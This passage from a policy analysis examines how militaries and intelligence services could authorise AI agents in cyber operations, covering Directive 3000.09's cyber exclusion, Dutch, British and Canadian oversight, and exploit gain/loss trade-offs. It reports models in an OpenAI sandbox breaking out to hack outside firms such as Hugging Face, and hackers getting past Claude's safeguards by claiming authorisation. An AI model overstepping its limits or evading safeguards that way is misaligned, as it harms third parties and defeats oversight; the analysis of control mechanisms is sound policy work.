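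### A server that also runs a hospital's records

Suppose the United States is at war with the navy's government, and an agent has orders to disable the fuel-scheduling server. Once inside, the agent finds that the server is a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that shares physical hardware with others. The hardware belongs to a commercial data centre and also runs a hospital's medication records.

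The agent could finish the job by deleting the fuel schedule, locking the navy's staff out of their accounts, or switching off the physical machine. Switching off the machine would be the quickest and most thorough option, but the hospital would also lose its records.

The hospital's presence does not protect the fuel schedule. Deleting the schedule would probably still be lawful, provided the deletion left the hospital's records untouched. Switching off the machine would be very hard to justify when a less harmful method was available. How the agent proceeds depends on the kind of approval it has.

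If a person must approve each action, the agent stops and reports what it has found. Planners redo their estimate of the harm to civilians, the lawyer advises, and the commander picks a method or calls the operation off. This protects the hospital best, but only if the agent's report mentions the hospital. A request to "shut down the machine that runs the fuel server" would look like the operation everyone had already agreed to. The delay also gives the navy's technicians more time to find the implant.

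If the agent is approved to act within fixed limits, the result depends on how the order is worded. The order might allow the agent to delete the navy's data, forbid it to interrupt any civilian system, and require it to stop if it cannot tell the two apart. The agent could then delete the schedule at once but could not switch off the machine. A stricter order might forbid any action on hardware that civilians also use. The agent would then have to leave the schedule alone, and the ships would get their fuel. Shared hardware is so common in commercial data centres that the stricter wording would put many military targets out of reach.

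A general approval might tell the agent to stop the navy's fuel deliveries by cyber means. That order does not distinguish between deleting the schedule and switching off the machine, and the agent could also move on to the fuel company's payroll or the harbour's pumps. But a commander's order cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. Somebody still has to judge whether delaying the ships is worth the risk to patients, and under this order the agent would make that judgement. The commander would remain responsible for the result without having considered it.

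All of these arrangements depend on noticing that the hospital uses the same physical machine. The machine may show no sign of its other users, and an agent that works quickly may not check for them. A human team could also miss the hospital, but a team that spends weeks studying the network has more chances to discover it.

### The Pentagon's autonomy rules leave out cyber

The Pentagon's best-known policy on machines that choose their own targets is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The 2012 version, *DoDD 3000.09*, also contained a cyberspace exclusion. A software agent that chooses which server to attack therefore does not face the directive's approvals for a drone that chooses which tank to attack.

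Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before the Pentagon formally develops them, and a slightly different three must approve them before it fields them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. The primer also says that a system must be tested again if the way it operates changes, for instance through machine learning. Retesting would be a heavy burden for cyber agents, because AI companies replace their leading models every few months.

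The directive says weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The government has deliberately kept the word "appropriate" flexible. The Congressional Research Service explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it by hand. When the 2012 version was still in force, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

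One of the directive's rules would suit the hospital case well. A weapon must complete its task within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A commander could put the same rule into an order for a cyber agent, but the directive does not require this.

Deleting the exclusion might change less than it seems. The directive also exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects and follow a separate Pentagon policy, and an agent that only disables servers could arguably qualify. Even with the exclusion in place, the law of war applies to cyber agents, and classified policy may impose tests like those in the directive.

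### Has recent AI policy changed this?

Policies from 2025 and 2026 have put the directive under pressure but have not visibly changed how it treats cyber. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The order makes legal review more important because, if a vendor cannot forbid a use that the law allows, the law and the Pentagon's own policies become the main limits on what an agent may do.

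On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. It also replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. Its public text calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and keeps commanders accountable for meeting legal obligations on privacy and civil liberties. The public text contains no rule specifically for cyber operations that AI carries out, though the classified annex may.

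The update was due in early September. No new version appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can read. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, so some members of Congress may know more.

Congress has mostly debated autonomy in physical weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, worried that a quick rewrite could compress testing or weaken human judgement over the use of force. Liang describes a Senate committee's draft of the next defence act that would require operators to be able to supervise and shut down autonomous systems, and would require records of how each system selected its targets. The House draft leaves more to the Pentagon. Neither had become law when Liang wrote that summer.

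Such records would help a lawyer investigate what happened to the hospital. But it is unclear whether rules written for drones would apply to software that plans an operation, chooses the tools and carries it out. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as one weapon system. That would describe a cyber agent better than the current definitions do, because the same program can carry out the whole chain, but it would not affect cyber operations while the exclusion remained.

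### Approving a class of actions in advance

Armed forces already make some decisions about force ahead of time. Rules of engagement specify when a ship's captain can fire, so the captain doesn't have to seek approval from the capital during a missile attack. Similar rules for cyber operations might authorize a class of actions, such as locking accounts on an enemy's military logistics servers, and let the agent choose which accounts to lock and when.

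*Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an Army project for agents that would watch the service's networks and automatically act against intruders. Defence is an easier place to start than attack because the Army owns these networks, can find out what runs on them, and can usually reconnect a computer that an agent has cut off by mistake. It has none of these advantages in an enemy's network.

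Advance approval works best when the limits turn a legal judgement into a factual check. A separate program can test whether a command is going to one of 40 listed servers. The White House's August 2026 programme for private companies sets limits based on whether an operation is likely to cause a death or amount to a use of force, which is much harder for software to test. Just Security notes that keeping an operation below those thresholds is far from straightforward. The agent would have to predict consequences outside the network, which planners now spend weeks doing.

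This is why the targets need to be known in advance. Planners can study a list of servers, and another agency can ask them to remove one, but neither is possible for a server the agent has yet to discover. An order could let the agent explore freely and allow effects only on listed machines, but exploring can still take it across a border or expose an implant. Just Security recommends a narrow set of targets for AI operations under the August programme, limited to cases where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk.

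The effects also need to be reversible. Locking the navy's accounts for six hours can be undone, as can encrypting the schedule if the key is kept, but wiping the server may be permanent. The Cipher Brief article on human oversight makes the same distinction and also separates effects that stay contained from those that spread. Restoring the data does not always undo the harm. A technician might recover the hospital's records within an hour, but a patient could receive the wrong dose in the meantime.

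Finally, operators need to be able to stop the agent. If the agent runs on the command's computers and reaches the target through an implant, operators can cut the connection. If it runs inside the target network and contacts them only once a day to avoid notice, an order to stop could take a day to arrive.

There is also good reason to doubt that an agent will always stay within its limits. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing several models together on a narrow cyber task inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. According to Just Security, the models found and exploited many previously unknown flaws and broke into the systems of outside companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face. They did so in pursuit of their assigned task, although OpenAI had not intended this and had taken steps to prevent it. An agent that breaks its limits to complete a task would be a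 poor candidate for advance approval, however carefully a lawyer had defined those limits.

Oktenli proposes enforcing the limits outside the model. A separate mechanism would check each proposed action against the commander's authority and block anything beyond it, regardless of the model's output. He points out that the hackers who used Claude in 2025 got past its safeguards by presenting the work as authorised. An agent in a hostile network faces a similar danger because it reads files that the enemy wrote.

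An outside check would stop an agent from attacking an unlisted server, but it would not reveal that a listed server also keeps a hospital's records. Requiring the agent to stop when in doubt creates a different weakness, since a defender could label every military server as medical. Abusing a hospital's protection like this may break the law of war, but it would take almost no effort to try. Oktenli offers a design but reports no tests of it, so the design's value in a real operation is hard to judge.

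### Authority without the time to use it

A supervisor who approves actions in advance can still intervene, but may have little chance to do so in practice. Oktenli argues that if an agent finishes an action before anyone can step in, it has in effect acted without authority. The commander is then responsible for the consequences of a decision they never made.

He proposes that the agent pause before any high-stakes action, wait for a fixed period, and abort if no authorisation comes. It could continue low-stakes, reversible work without pausing. In the fuel case, the agent could search the network and prepare the deletion alone, then wait an hour for a person to confirm it. An hour's delay matters little in an operation planned weeks ahead, but it could defeat the purpose when the agent is trying to cut off a hacker who is moving between machines. A pause at the end also does not help if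 the damage comes from a small earlier step, such as the password reset that locks out a civilian system.

Supporters of advance approval can reply that the commander made a decision by signing the limits, just as commanders do when they launch a missile they cannot recall. This argument is persuasive if the agent performs a tested action on a server that planners have studied. It is much weaker if nobody foresaw the agent's choice. For example, a commander who did not know that a hospital used the server did not decide to put the hospital's patients at risk.

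The Cipher Brief article concludes that responsibility has to move towards the people who decide what a system may do, including its developers, its testers and the commanders who set its authority. In a cyber command, a lawyer would draft the limits and an officer would sign them, and both would know they might have to answer for what an agent does weeks later on a server unknown to them when they approved the limits.

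## How do allied services approve operations, and what happened when one relaxed prior approval?

Britain, Canada and the Netherlands normally require a minister's approval before their services break into foreign computers, but they differ on whether someone independent must also agree beforehand. The best evidence on delay comes from the Netherlands, which in July 2024 replaced part of its independent prior approval for investigations of state hackers with supervision during operations. The services hardly used the new rules in the first year and a half. The supervisor lacked offices and staff for much of that time, and a legal dispute kept one automated technique out of use altogether.

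### Britain and Canada

A British intelligence agency that wants to hack a computer to get information normally needs a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister decides whether the hacking is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must then review and approve that decision before the agency can act.

In an urgent case the agency can start as soon as it has the warrant. The commissioner must decide whether to approve it by the end of the third working day after it was issued. If the commissioner refuses, the agency must stop as soon as it can, and the commissioner can order it to destroy what it collected. For a warrant issued on a Friday night, the deadline is the following Wednesday, and an AI agent could have finished the operation long before then.

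The National Cyber Force, a joint unit of the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies, carries out Britain's effects operations. A minister can authorise these under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which covers acts abroad that might otherwise be illegal in Britain. One authorisation can cover a whole operation or a described class of acts. No judge has to approve the authorisation first, although the commissioners inspect how the agencies use it. In 2023 the force published three principles for its operations. They should be accountable, meaning lawful and answerable to ministers; precise, meaning they hit the intended target at the intended time; and calibrated, meaning planners have weighed their effects beforehand. These principles are too general to settle whether software may choose the next server.

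Canada's signals intelligence agency is the Communications Security Establishment (CSE). Its 2019 statute separates active operations, which disrupt or influence foreign targets, from defensive ones, which protect important Canadian systems. The defence minister authorises both for up to a year. An active operation also needs the foreign minister's request or consent. For a defensive operation, the defence minister only has to consult the foreign minister. The statute forbids operations that intentionally kill or injure anyone, or that obstruct justice or democracy.

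CSE has reported only a handful of these authorisations a year, but one authorisation can cover many operations, so the count is a poor measure of activity. An AI agent would benefit from such broad permission, but Canada's review agency, NSIRA, objected to the breadth in its first review of the system. It found that CSE's applications described the classes of activity too vaguely for ministers to appreciate their scope.

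A separate Intelligence Commissioner must approve CSE's authorisations for collecting foreign intelligence, but not those for active and defensive operations. Britain makes a similar distinction. Both countries apply their independent check mainly to collection, probably because the check is meant to protect privacy, and copying a ministry's email exposes more people's private lives than wiping its server. The American directive of 2012 instead added reviews for effects operations and left the rules for most collection unchanged.

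### The Dutch board that can say no

The Netherlands has a civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, and a military one, the MIVD. Under the country's 2017 intelligence act, each service must ask its minister for permission before it hacks, taps or intercepts in bulk. If the minister agrees, the request goes to the TIB, an independent board whose decision is binding. The board has two members with long experience as judges and one technical expert.

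Suppose the MIVD wants to copy the hostile navy's fuel schedule. The TIB would check that the hacking is necessary and proportionate to its aim, that no less intrusive method would work, that the operation is as targeted as possible, and that the request meets the act's formal requirements. Permission usually lasts three months, and the TIB must review each renewal. A second body, the CTIVD, supervises the services during and after an operation.

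The TIB's annual report for 2025 includes the kind of figures that the American system keeps secret. The board, whose staff reached 17 by the end of the year, ruled on 4,615 requests in 2025, almost 4 percent more than in 2024. It dealt with about 96 percent of them within a week of the minister's approval. The report does not include the time a service spent writing the request or the minister spent considering it.

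The TIB found 206 requests, or 4.5 percent, unlawful. The services later won approval for nearly 70 percent of these by correcting or narrowing them, while 60 ultimately failed, a little more than one a week. Avoidable mistakes, such as missing information, caused more than a quarter of the refusals of AIVD requests and about 15 percent of those of MIVD requests. The board attributed these mistakes partly to the AIVD's decision to do less internal legal checking.

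Some of those 60 involved people or companies that were not under suspicion but might hold information about someone who was. The TIB allows this in some circumstances, though not on the scale the services wanted. An AI agent that entered the navy's network through a contractor's computer would raise the same objection.

If a service learns that it must act within seven days and cannot wait for the normal procedure, the minister can also give permission orally, and the operation can start at once. The TIB rules afterwards, and the service may have to destroy everything it gathered. The services used this procedure for 2.9 percent of requests in 2025, down from 5.7 percent in 2023.

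### What the temporary act changed

The services nevertheless complained that the 2017 act made them too slow against state hackers, who can switch servers faster than an agency can get a new permission. An official evaluation gave them some independent support. It found the act a poor fit for the technical complexity and pace of operations, according to the parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Hammelburg c.s* (Hammelburg, 2023).

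Parliament responded with a temporary act, which took effect on 1 July 2024 and expires four years later. It applies to investigations of countries with an offensive cyber programme against the Netherlands, mainly Russia and China. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en van Defensie* (2025), the first evaluation sent to the lower house by the ministers responsible for the services, describes the act's aim as more speed and agility with strong safeguards.

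The TIB still has to approve a hacking operation in advance. But the head of a service can now approve the exploration of a computer system before a break-in, without approval from the minister or the TIB. Once the TIB has approved an operation, the service can also add new identifiers for the same target without a new request. If the navy moved its fuel schedule to another server, for example, the MIVD could report the change to the CTIVD and continue the operation.

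In exchange, the CTIVD's supervision of these steps became binding. Previously it could only criticise an unlawful operation, but it can now end the use of a power, order the service to destroy data, or both. The act also lets a minister appeal either body's rulings to the country's highest administrative court.

This is an alternative to asking permission for every step. Two Dutch academics, Jacobs and Jansen, go further in *Factsheet voorgenomen wijzigingen in de Wet op de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten*, arguing for relying mainly on supervision during and after an operation. Jacobs was a member of the committee that evaluated the 2017 act.

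### Fifteen months without full supervision

The CTIVD could not do its new job when the act took effect. CTIVD (2025) told parliament that in 2022 the government had promised it ten extra posts and office space for them, but the space took years to arrive. It moved into a temporary second office in April 2025, resumed hiring, and reached full supervision on 1 October 2025. The TIB would not assess requests under the new act unless the CTIVD could supervise the operations that followed. The lack of office space therefore contributed to a 15-month delay in fully applying a law meant to speed up the services.

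Use of the temporary act stayed low. In 2025 the TIB received 70 requests under it, or 1.5 percent of its total. By the ministers' evaluation that December, the services had piloted adding identifiers to running operations in only three requests.

The services told the evaluators that the act had helped, saying that adding identifiers had made operations more effective and that bulk interception had improved their view of state hackers. These findings came from interviews inside the two services, which had asked for the powers. The ministers concluded that it was too early to tell whether the act had met its aim.

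The board was less positive. A service that asks to renew an operation must report what the operation has produced so far, and TIB (2025) could not see in these reports the significant extra results that the act was supposed to bring from hacking. It had similar doubts about intercepting internet cables, but the ministers rejected those doubts in *Beantwoording vragen invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2026). The TIB also has a stake in this, because the act took away part of its role. But it reads every renewal request, and it also thought it was too early for a full verdict.

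The ministers found that some approval decisions under the temporary act took more than four weeks, which was longer than usual. The TIB said this happened in only a limited number of operations and blamed the right of appeal. The board used to explain only what was wrong with a request. Now that a court might replace a ruling with its own, the board felt it had to cover every legal point, including those that raised no problem.

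Only one appeal had gone to judgment by the end of 2025. The defence minister won it in May of that year because the board had misunderstood how broad the permission was and how the service would reduce the data. The appeal corrected that mistake, but preparing for possible appeals slowed the review of other operations.

In another case, a service asked to renew an operation that had been running for years, this time under the new temporary act. The TIB expected to find the request unlawful and worried that the operation would have to stop during an appeal. It suggested that the service also apply under the 2017 act, and approved that request straight away.

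Neither act sets a deadline for the TIB. In Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), the ministers confirmed in April that the TIB's procedure was no faster under the temporary act. They were considering a legal deadline, but the TIB had reservations about it. The temporary act saves time by removing the need for some requests, and by April services had avoided very few.

Supervision has been mild so far. By December 2025 the CTIVD had not issued any binding rulings that an operation was unlawful. It said that talking to the services had been enough, and that its power to stop them made those conversations more effective. That is plausible, but the CTIVD had been fully at work for only two months and had few chances to test it.

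### Automated analysis that nobody switched on

The act was also supposed to make it easier to run automated analysis on metadata from bulk interception, such as who contacted whom and when, but not the content of the messages. The CTIVD would supervise this analysis with its new binding powers. In April 2026, almost two years after the act took effect, the services still weren't using the power to run this analysis.

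The services disagree with the TIB and CTIVD about which kinds of analysis the relevant article of the 2017 act covers. The services think it covers only analysis meant to identify people or organisations for a current investigation. They regard other processing as technical support, which falls under a different article. The TIB and CTIVD think the article's stricter rules apply at every stage before the data can enter an intelligence investigation.

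The ministers called the situation worrying and said it made the services less able to spot threats. They hoped for an agreement or, failing that, an appeal that would let the court decide. But a minister can appeal only against a ruling, and the services were holding back from activity that might lead to one.

The two sides first had to agree on when a computer's work counts as using an intelligence power and when it is only preparation, so faster reviewers would not have solved the problem. The same question would come up constantly with an AI agent, because the agent sorts data, draws conclusions and chooses its next target in one continuous process.

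Practical problems kept another of the act's changes from taking effect. A former interior minister, speaking also for the defence minister, had promised parliament that the services would filter out traffic from platforms such as Netflix and Spotify before analysing intercepted data. The temporary act dropped that requirement for investigations of state hackers, since a hacker can hide an attack in such traffic. The requirement still applied to other investigations, and running two collection systems proved too demanding, so the services kept filtering everything. The ministers proposed ending the early filtering for all investigations, and neither supervisor objected.

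The government now wants to replace both acts. It opened a public consultation on a new bill in August 2026, promising that the services would recognise threats faster (Rijksoverheid's *Start consultatie nieuwe Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten* (2026)). The bill would merge the TIB and CTIVD into one supervisor. Both bodies had wanted this, but CTIVD (2026) announced in September that they considered the bill unbalanced because it expanded powers and reduced safeguards. According to Dagblad010's *Forse kritiek toezichthouders op nieuwe wet inlichtingendiensten* (2026), they also questioned its provisions on automation, including AI, and said the new supervisor would get too little money and too few people. The CTIVD's wait for offices is a reason to take that last complaint seriously. The bill was still a proposal in mid-October.

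### Supervising an operation that finishes overnight

None of the Dutch figures measures the work of an AI agent. They also concern intelligence gathering, so they don't show how long the Dutch armed forces would need to approve an attack. In September 2025, the CTIVD announced an exploratory inquiry into the services' use of AI and automated analysis, according to its *Jaarverslag 2025*. It planned first to learn broadly which applications the services have and what risks they pose to citizens' rights, and then to decide whether to examine their legality.

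A week's wait for the TIB would add little to a human team's months of work inside the navy's network, but it would be about ten times as long as the 15-hour intrusion in the UK AI Security Institute's test. The board already handles nearly 100 requests a week, and it would struggle if agents let the services pursue several times as many targets, unless each permission covered more.

Adding identifiers is the part of the Dutch model that would suit an AI agent best. The board approves the target once, and the agent can then follow that target to a new server without waiting for another approval. The permission does not cover anyone else the agent encounters, and the CTIVD can check the record of identifiers it added.

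But the CTIVD has to notice a problem in time to act on it. So far it has relied on reports from the services, inspections of their systems and conversations with their staff, which suit operations that last for months. If an agent finished overnight, the CTIVD would in practice review the operation the next morning, after it had ended. If the operation was for collection, the CTIVD could still limit the harm by ordering the service to destroy the copied fuel schedule. But if the agent had wiped the navy's server, an order could not restore the data.

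## What is lost when an exploit or access is discovered, and does AI change the calculation?

An agency that loses an exploit can look for another flaw and build a replacement. When it loses an access, the intelligence from that network stops, and getting back in may take years. It loses the most when one discovery exposes the same tool in many networks. AI makes exploits easier to replace, but this changes the calculation much more for a unit that builds a separate tool for each target than for one that reuses the same tool across many targets.

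### Losing the exploit and losing the access

Suppose a unit used a flaw in the hostile navy's mail software to break in, then put an implant on the server that schedules fuel. If the software's maker happens to fix the flaw, the exploit stops working on every machine that gets the update, but the implant can keep sending out files. If a technician reinstalls the fuel server because it is slow, the implant disappears, but the exploit still works and the unit can break in again. The unit loses both if the technician finds the implant and someone works out how it got there.

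An exploit is worth roughly what it costs to replace. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, estimates that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost the Marine Corps $125 million to $375 million over five years. That is $5 million to $15 million a year for each of the five. The model's inputs were only rough estimates.

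An access is harder to value because its worth lies in intelligence it has not yet produced. The Cipher Brief's 2017 article *Cyber Warriors and Cyber Spies Struggle to Strike Balance* uses the hunt for Osama bin Laden as a comparison. American officials could have seized or killed one of his couriers, but they left the courier alone, and he eventually led them to the compound in Pakistan. A year earlier, anyone estimating the courier's value as a source would have had to guess.

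A defender who discovers an access can also use it to feed the intruder false information, which can be worse than losing the access. Warner describes how British counterintelligence took control of German spies in the Second World War and fed misleading secrets to their spymasters. A navy that found the implant could do the same by leaving it in place and putting false fuel schedules on the server.

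### How one discovery spreads

Discovery may begin with an alert from security software, an odd connection in a traffic log, or a server that someone has clearly wiped. The navy's technicians copy the implant and look for how the intruder got in. If they have a recording of the network traffic, they may be able to recover the exploit itself.

Their analysis identifies features of the tool, such as a distinctive piece of code or an address it contacts. Security companies turn these features into signatures, patterns that their software can search for on every customer's machines. If the unit put the same implant into 19 other networks, it could lose access to all of them within days, even though nobody there had noticed anything wrong.

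The navy can then tell the software's maker, who will release a patch, or keep quiet and use the flaw against others. A patch does not end the danger for everyone. Chauvin points out in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that attackers can work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes, which leaves anyone who has not installed it exposed. Some industrial equipment rarely gets updates.

### Two ways the NSA lost its tools

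In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools and offered to auction the rest. It released a final large batch in April 2017. The tools came from the Equation Group, security companies' name for the NSA's hackers. They included EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows, and DoublePulsar, a backdoor, or hidden way into a machine.

Other attackers quickly picked up the leaked tools. Some were used in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which each caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw behind two of the other leaked exploits in March 2017, a month before the final release, but the patch protected only machines that had it installed.

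The NSA lost many tools at once because someone obtained its collection of them, which could happen without any operation going wrong. Being cautious about each target would not have prevented the loss. The leak is better evidence about the danger of storing tools in one place than about the danger of using them.

A case that became public two years later is closer to the fear operators describe. Symantec's *Buckeye* reported that the hacking group Buckeye had been using a variant of the DoublePulsar backdoor since 31 March 2016, at least a year before the Shadow Brokers released DoublePulsar. Symantec did not name a country, but others link the group to China. Buckeye used the backdoor against a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, against a school or university in Belgium.

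Buckeye delivered the backdoor with its own exploit tool, which relied on two Windows flaws then unknown to Microsoft. Microsoft patched one in March 2017 and the other in March 2019, six months after Symantec reported it. The first version of the tool worked only on older 32-bit systems, but the September 2016 version also worked on 64-bit systems.

Symantec could not establish how Buckeye got the backdoor. It thought the group might have rebuilt the tool from traffic captured during an Equation Group attack, and found less support for theft from a badly secured server or a leak by an insider. Buckeye's variant differed from the leaked one, had code for newer versions of Windows, and was disguised, possibly by its original developers.

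If Buckeye rebuilt the tool from captured traffic, one use against one target gave a rival a working version of it, with no public sign that this had happened. Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, told CBS News that the company had never seen this before and that it was surprising the group had used the tools for two years without anyone noticing. An agency in this position could keep treating an exploit as secret long after an adversary had learned it.

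The case also renewed an argument about which flaws the government should keep secret. American officials decide this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, weighing the intelligence a flaw could bring against the danger of leaving everybody's software unrepaired. Neil Jenkins, a former Homeland Security adviser, told CyberScoop that the wide use of Windows should have been reason enough to disclose this one. Rosa Smothers, a former CIA analyst, saw the case for disclosure but also the value of a flaw that could open a terrorist's phone. The NSA has said in the past that it discloses 91 percent of the flaws it finds. That percentage is a poor measure of the harm to public security, since the flaws worth keeping are likely to be among the most dangerous.

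### Who argues for waiting?

In an intelligence gain/loss assessment, the planners of an operation argue for what it would gain. For the fuel server, they would estimate how long the ships would stay in port and whether a missile or a diplomatic threat could do the same job. The analysts and operators who collect from the navy's network would explain what could be lost, including what the access produces, which other networks they reach with the same tools, and whether another source could replace the access.

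Collectors and planners cannot easily check each other's claims. The collectors know where else they have used an exploit, but secrecy may prevent them from telling the planners, who know the military plan. Each side has a reason to overstate its own case, and a benefit expected next week is easier to describe than intelligence that might arrive next year. The same dispute arose in the campaign against Islamic State.

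*Overcoming the Cyber Weapons Paradox* (Goines, 2017) examines an extreme version of the problem. Cyber Command's leader at the time wanted "loud" weapons, meant to be discovered and traced to the United States, to deter further attacks. Goines, an Air Force lawyer, warned that using one could ruin another agency's secret mission if both relied on the same flaw, because whoever approved the operation might not know about the mission. He proposed interagency groups to set priorities for using cyber weapons.

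Goines inferred from unclassified documents that no regular vetting of this kind existed. He may have underestimated how much vetting took place, since PPD-20 already directed planners to consult the intelligence agencies. He also describes a risk of delay that defenders of collection tend to leave out. A slow decision gives the adversary more time to find and patch the flaw, so the unit can lose the exploit before using it.

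Under the "dual hat" arrangement, one officer leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, and so is in charge of both sides in many of these disputes. That officer can order the NSA to help and can settle arguments that two separate chiefs might take to the Secretary of Defense. The NSA's mapping of foreign networks makes many of Cyber Command's attacks possible, and in 2017 the command still relied heavily on the agency's people and equipment. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber policy official, feared that after a split the NSA might concentrate on its own work and give the command less support.

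The arrangement also makes the outcome depend heavily on one person's priorities. An officer who came up through combat commands may weigh a lost source differently from one who spent a career in signals intelligence. In Congress, the armed services committees oversee Cyber Command, while the intelligence committees oversee the NSA. The Cipher Brief reported that most experts in 2017 thought a split between the two posts was inevitable and imminent, but General Rudd still held both in 2026.

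A dual-hatted officer cannot decide alone if the CIA or an allied service also has an implant in the navy's network, because that agency's leaders are also entitled to a say. No public record shows how often gain/loss assessments have stopped operations, so it is impossible to tell whether the dual-hat arrangement has favoured collection or attack overall.

### A simple rule for when to act

The trade-off can be written as an inequality. It is an illustration, and no agency is known to use it. A unit should act when

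B > p(T + nA)

B is the benefit of the operation, p is the chance that it leads to discovery, and T is the cost of replacing the exploit. n is the number of accesses that would be lost, and A is their average value. B, T and A must be in the same units, which is the hardest part in practice because nobody can say how many days of keeping ships stranded are worth a year of reading an admiral's email.

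Suppose disabling the fuel server is worth 10 and carries a 20 percent chance of discovery. The exploit would cost 5 to replace, and the unit has used it in 20 networks, where access to each is worth 4. The expected loss is 0.2 × (5 + 20 × 4), or 17, so the unit should refuse, even though the operation will probably go unnoticed.

If AI cuts the cost of a new exploit by 90%, to 0.5, the expected loss falls only to 16.1, so the unit should still refuse. Almost all of that loss comes from the 20 accesses at risk, which a cheaper exploit doesn't protect. If the unit also uses a separate exploit for each target, only one access is at risk and the expected loss falls to 0.9.

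| | Exploit costs 5 to replace | Exploit costs 0.5 to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Same exploit in 20 networks | 17 | 16.1 |
| Separate exploit for each network | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Using separate exploits accounts for nearly all of the reduction in expected loss, but the unit has to pay for them. Giving each of the 20 networks its own exploit would take 19 more, which would cost 95 at the old price and 9.5 at the new one. It would be cheaper to make one separate exploit for the attack on the fuel server and leave the other 19 networks alone. The price of that exploit plus the expected loss comes to 6.8 at the old price and 1.4 at the new one, so an operation worth 6 would pass the test only at the new price.

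Under this rule, the decision also depends heavily on the estimate of p, the chance of discovery. With the shared, expensive exploit, the unit should refuse whenever p is above about 12 percent. Few people could reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 15 percent one, so two honest officials could reach opposite conclusions. With a separate, cheap exploit, the operation would be worthwhile even if discovery were certain, because the unit would lose only 4.5.

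The rule has two important gaps. It leaves out the harm if others reuse the exploit, as in another WannaCry, and most of that harm would fall on companies and hospitals that had no say in the decision. It also assumes the exploit is the only link between targets. If the unit uses 20 different exploits but installs the same implant each time, or sends all the stolen files to the same server, one discovery can still expose all 20 networks.

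For many operations, the exploit is hardly worth protecting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* notes that mature cyber commands and intelligence agencies still mainly use known exploits against targets that have not installed the patch. If one of these exploits is discovered, the unit has little to replace, but it can still lose its access to the target.

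### How long did exploits last before AI?

The best-known evidence concerns zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research organisation, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group had collected over 14 years. FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017) reports that the average exploit lasted 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years and another quarter more than 9.5 years, and nothing about a flaw indicated in advance how long its exploit would last. Researchers typically needed 22 days to build an exploit once they had found a flaw.

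RAND also estimated that other people would find and publicly disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile within a year, or about six of every 100 exploits. Figures like these support keeping exploits for a long time and using them reluctantly, since an exploit that an agency does not use today will probably still work next year.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* urges care with these numbers because the collection was small and perhaps unusual, and because RAND measured how often flaws became public. An intelligence agency also needs to know how often a rival finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, as Buckeye did with the flaws in its exploit tool. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017) describes public research on zero-days as sparse.

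The later Marine Corps work produced much shorter times. Tierney and colleagues gathered data up to August 2022 on 233 flaws and sorted them by product. The median time a flaw stayed usable ranged from 58 days for web development tools to 1,169 days for home routers and similar equipment. It was 82 days for desktop operating systems such as Windows.

The two results do not contradict each other. The Marine Corps data included only flaws that somebody had found and fixed, so exploits that were still secret could not appear in it. The researchers also rarely knew when a flaw had entered the software, so they counted from the last major update before its discovery, which would understate the age of old flaws. The range between products is probably more useful than any single average, because a unit that relies on router flaws can wait much longer than one that relies on browser flaws.

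### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

These lifetimes come from a period when skilled people had to find nearly every flaw. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an AI model first discovered a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and through most of 2025 the number of reported discoveries stayed in single or double digits. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500. Mythos then found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

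Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports the same jump on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, where the best models went from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, wrote in Joyce Cyber's *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* that Mythos, given enough computing power, could find a way to exploit essentially anything.

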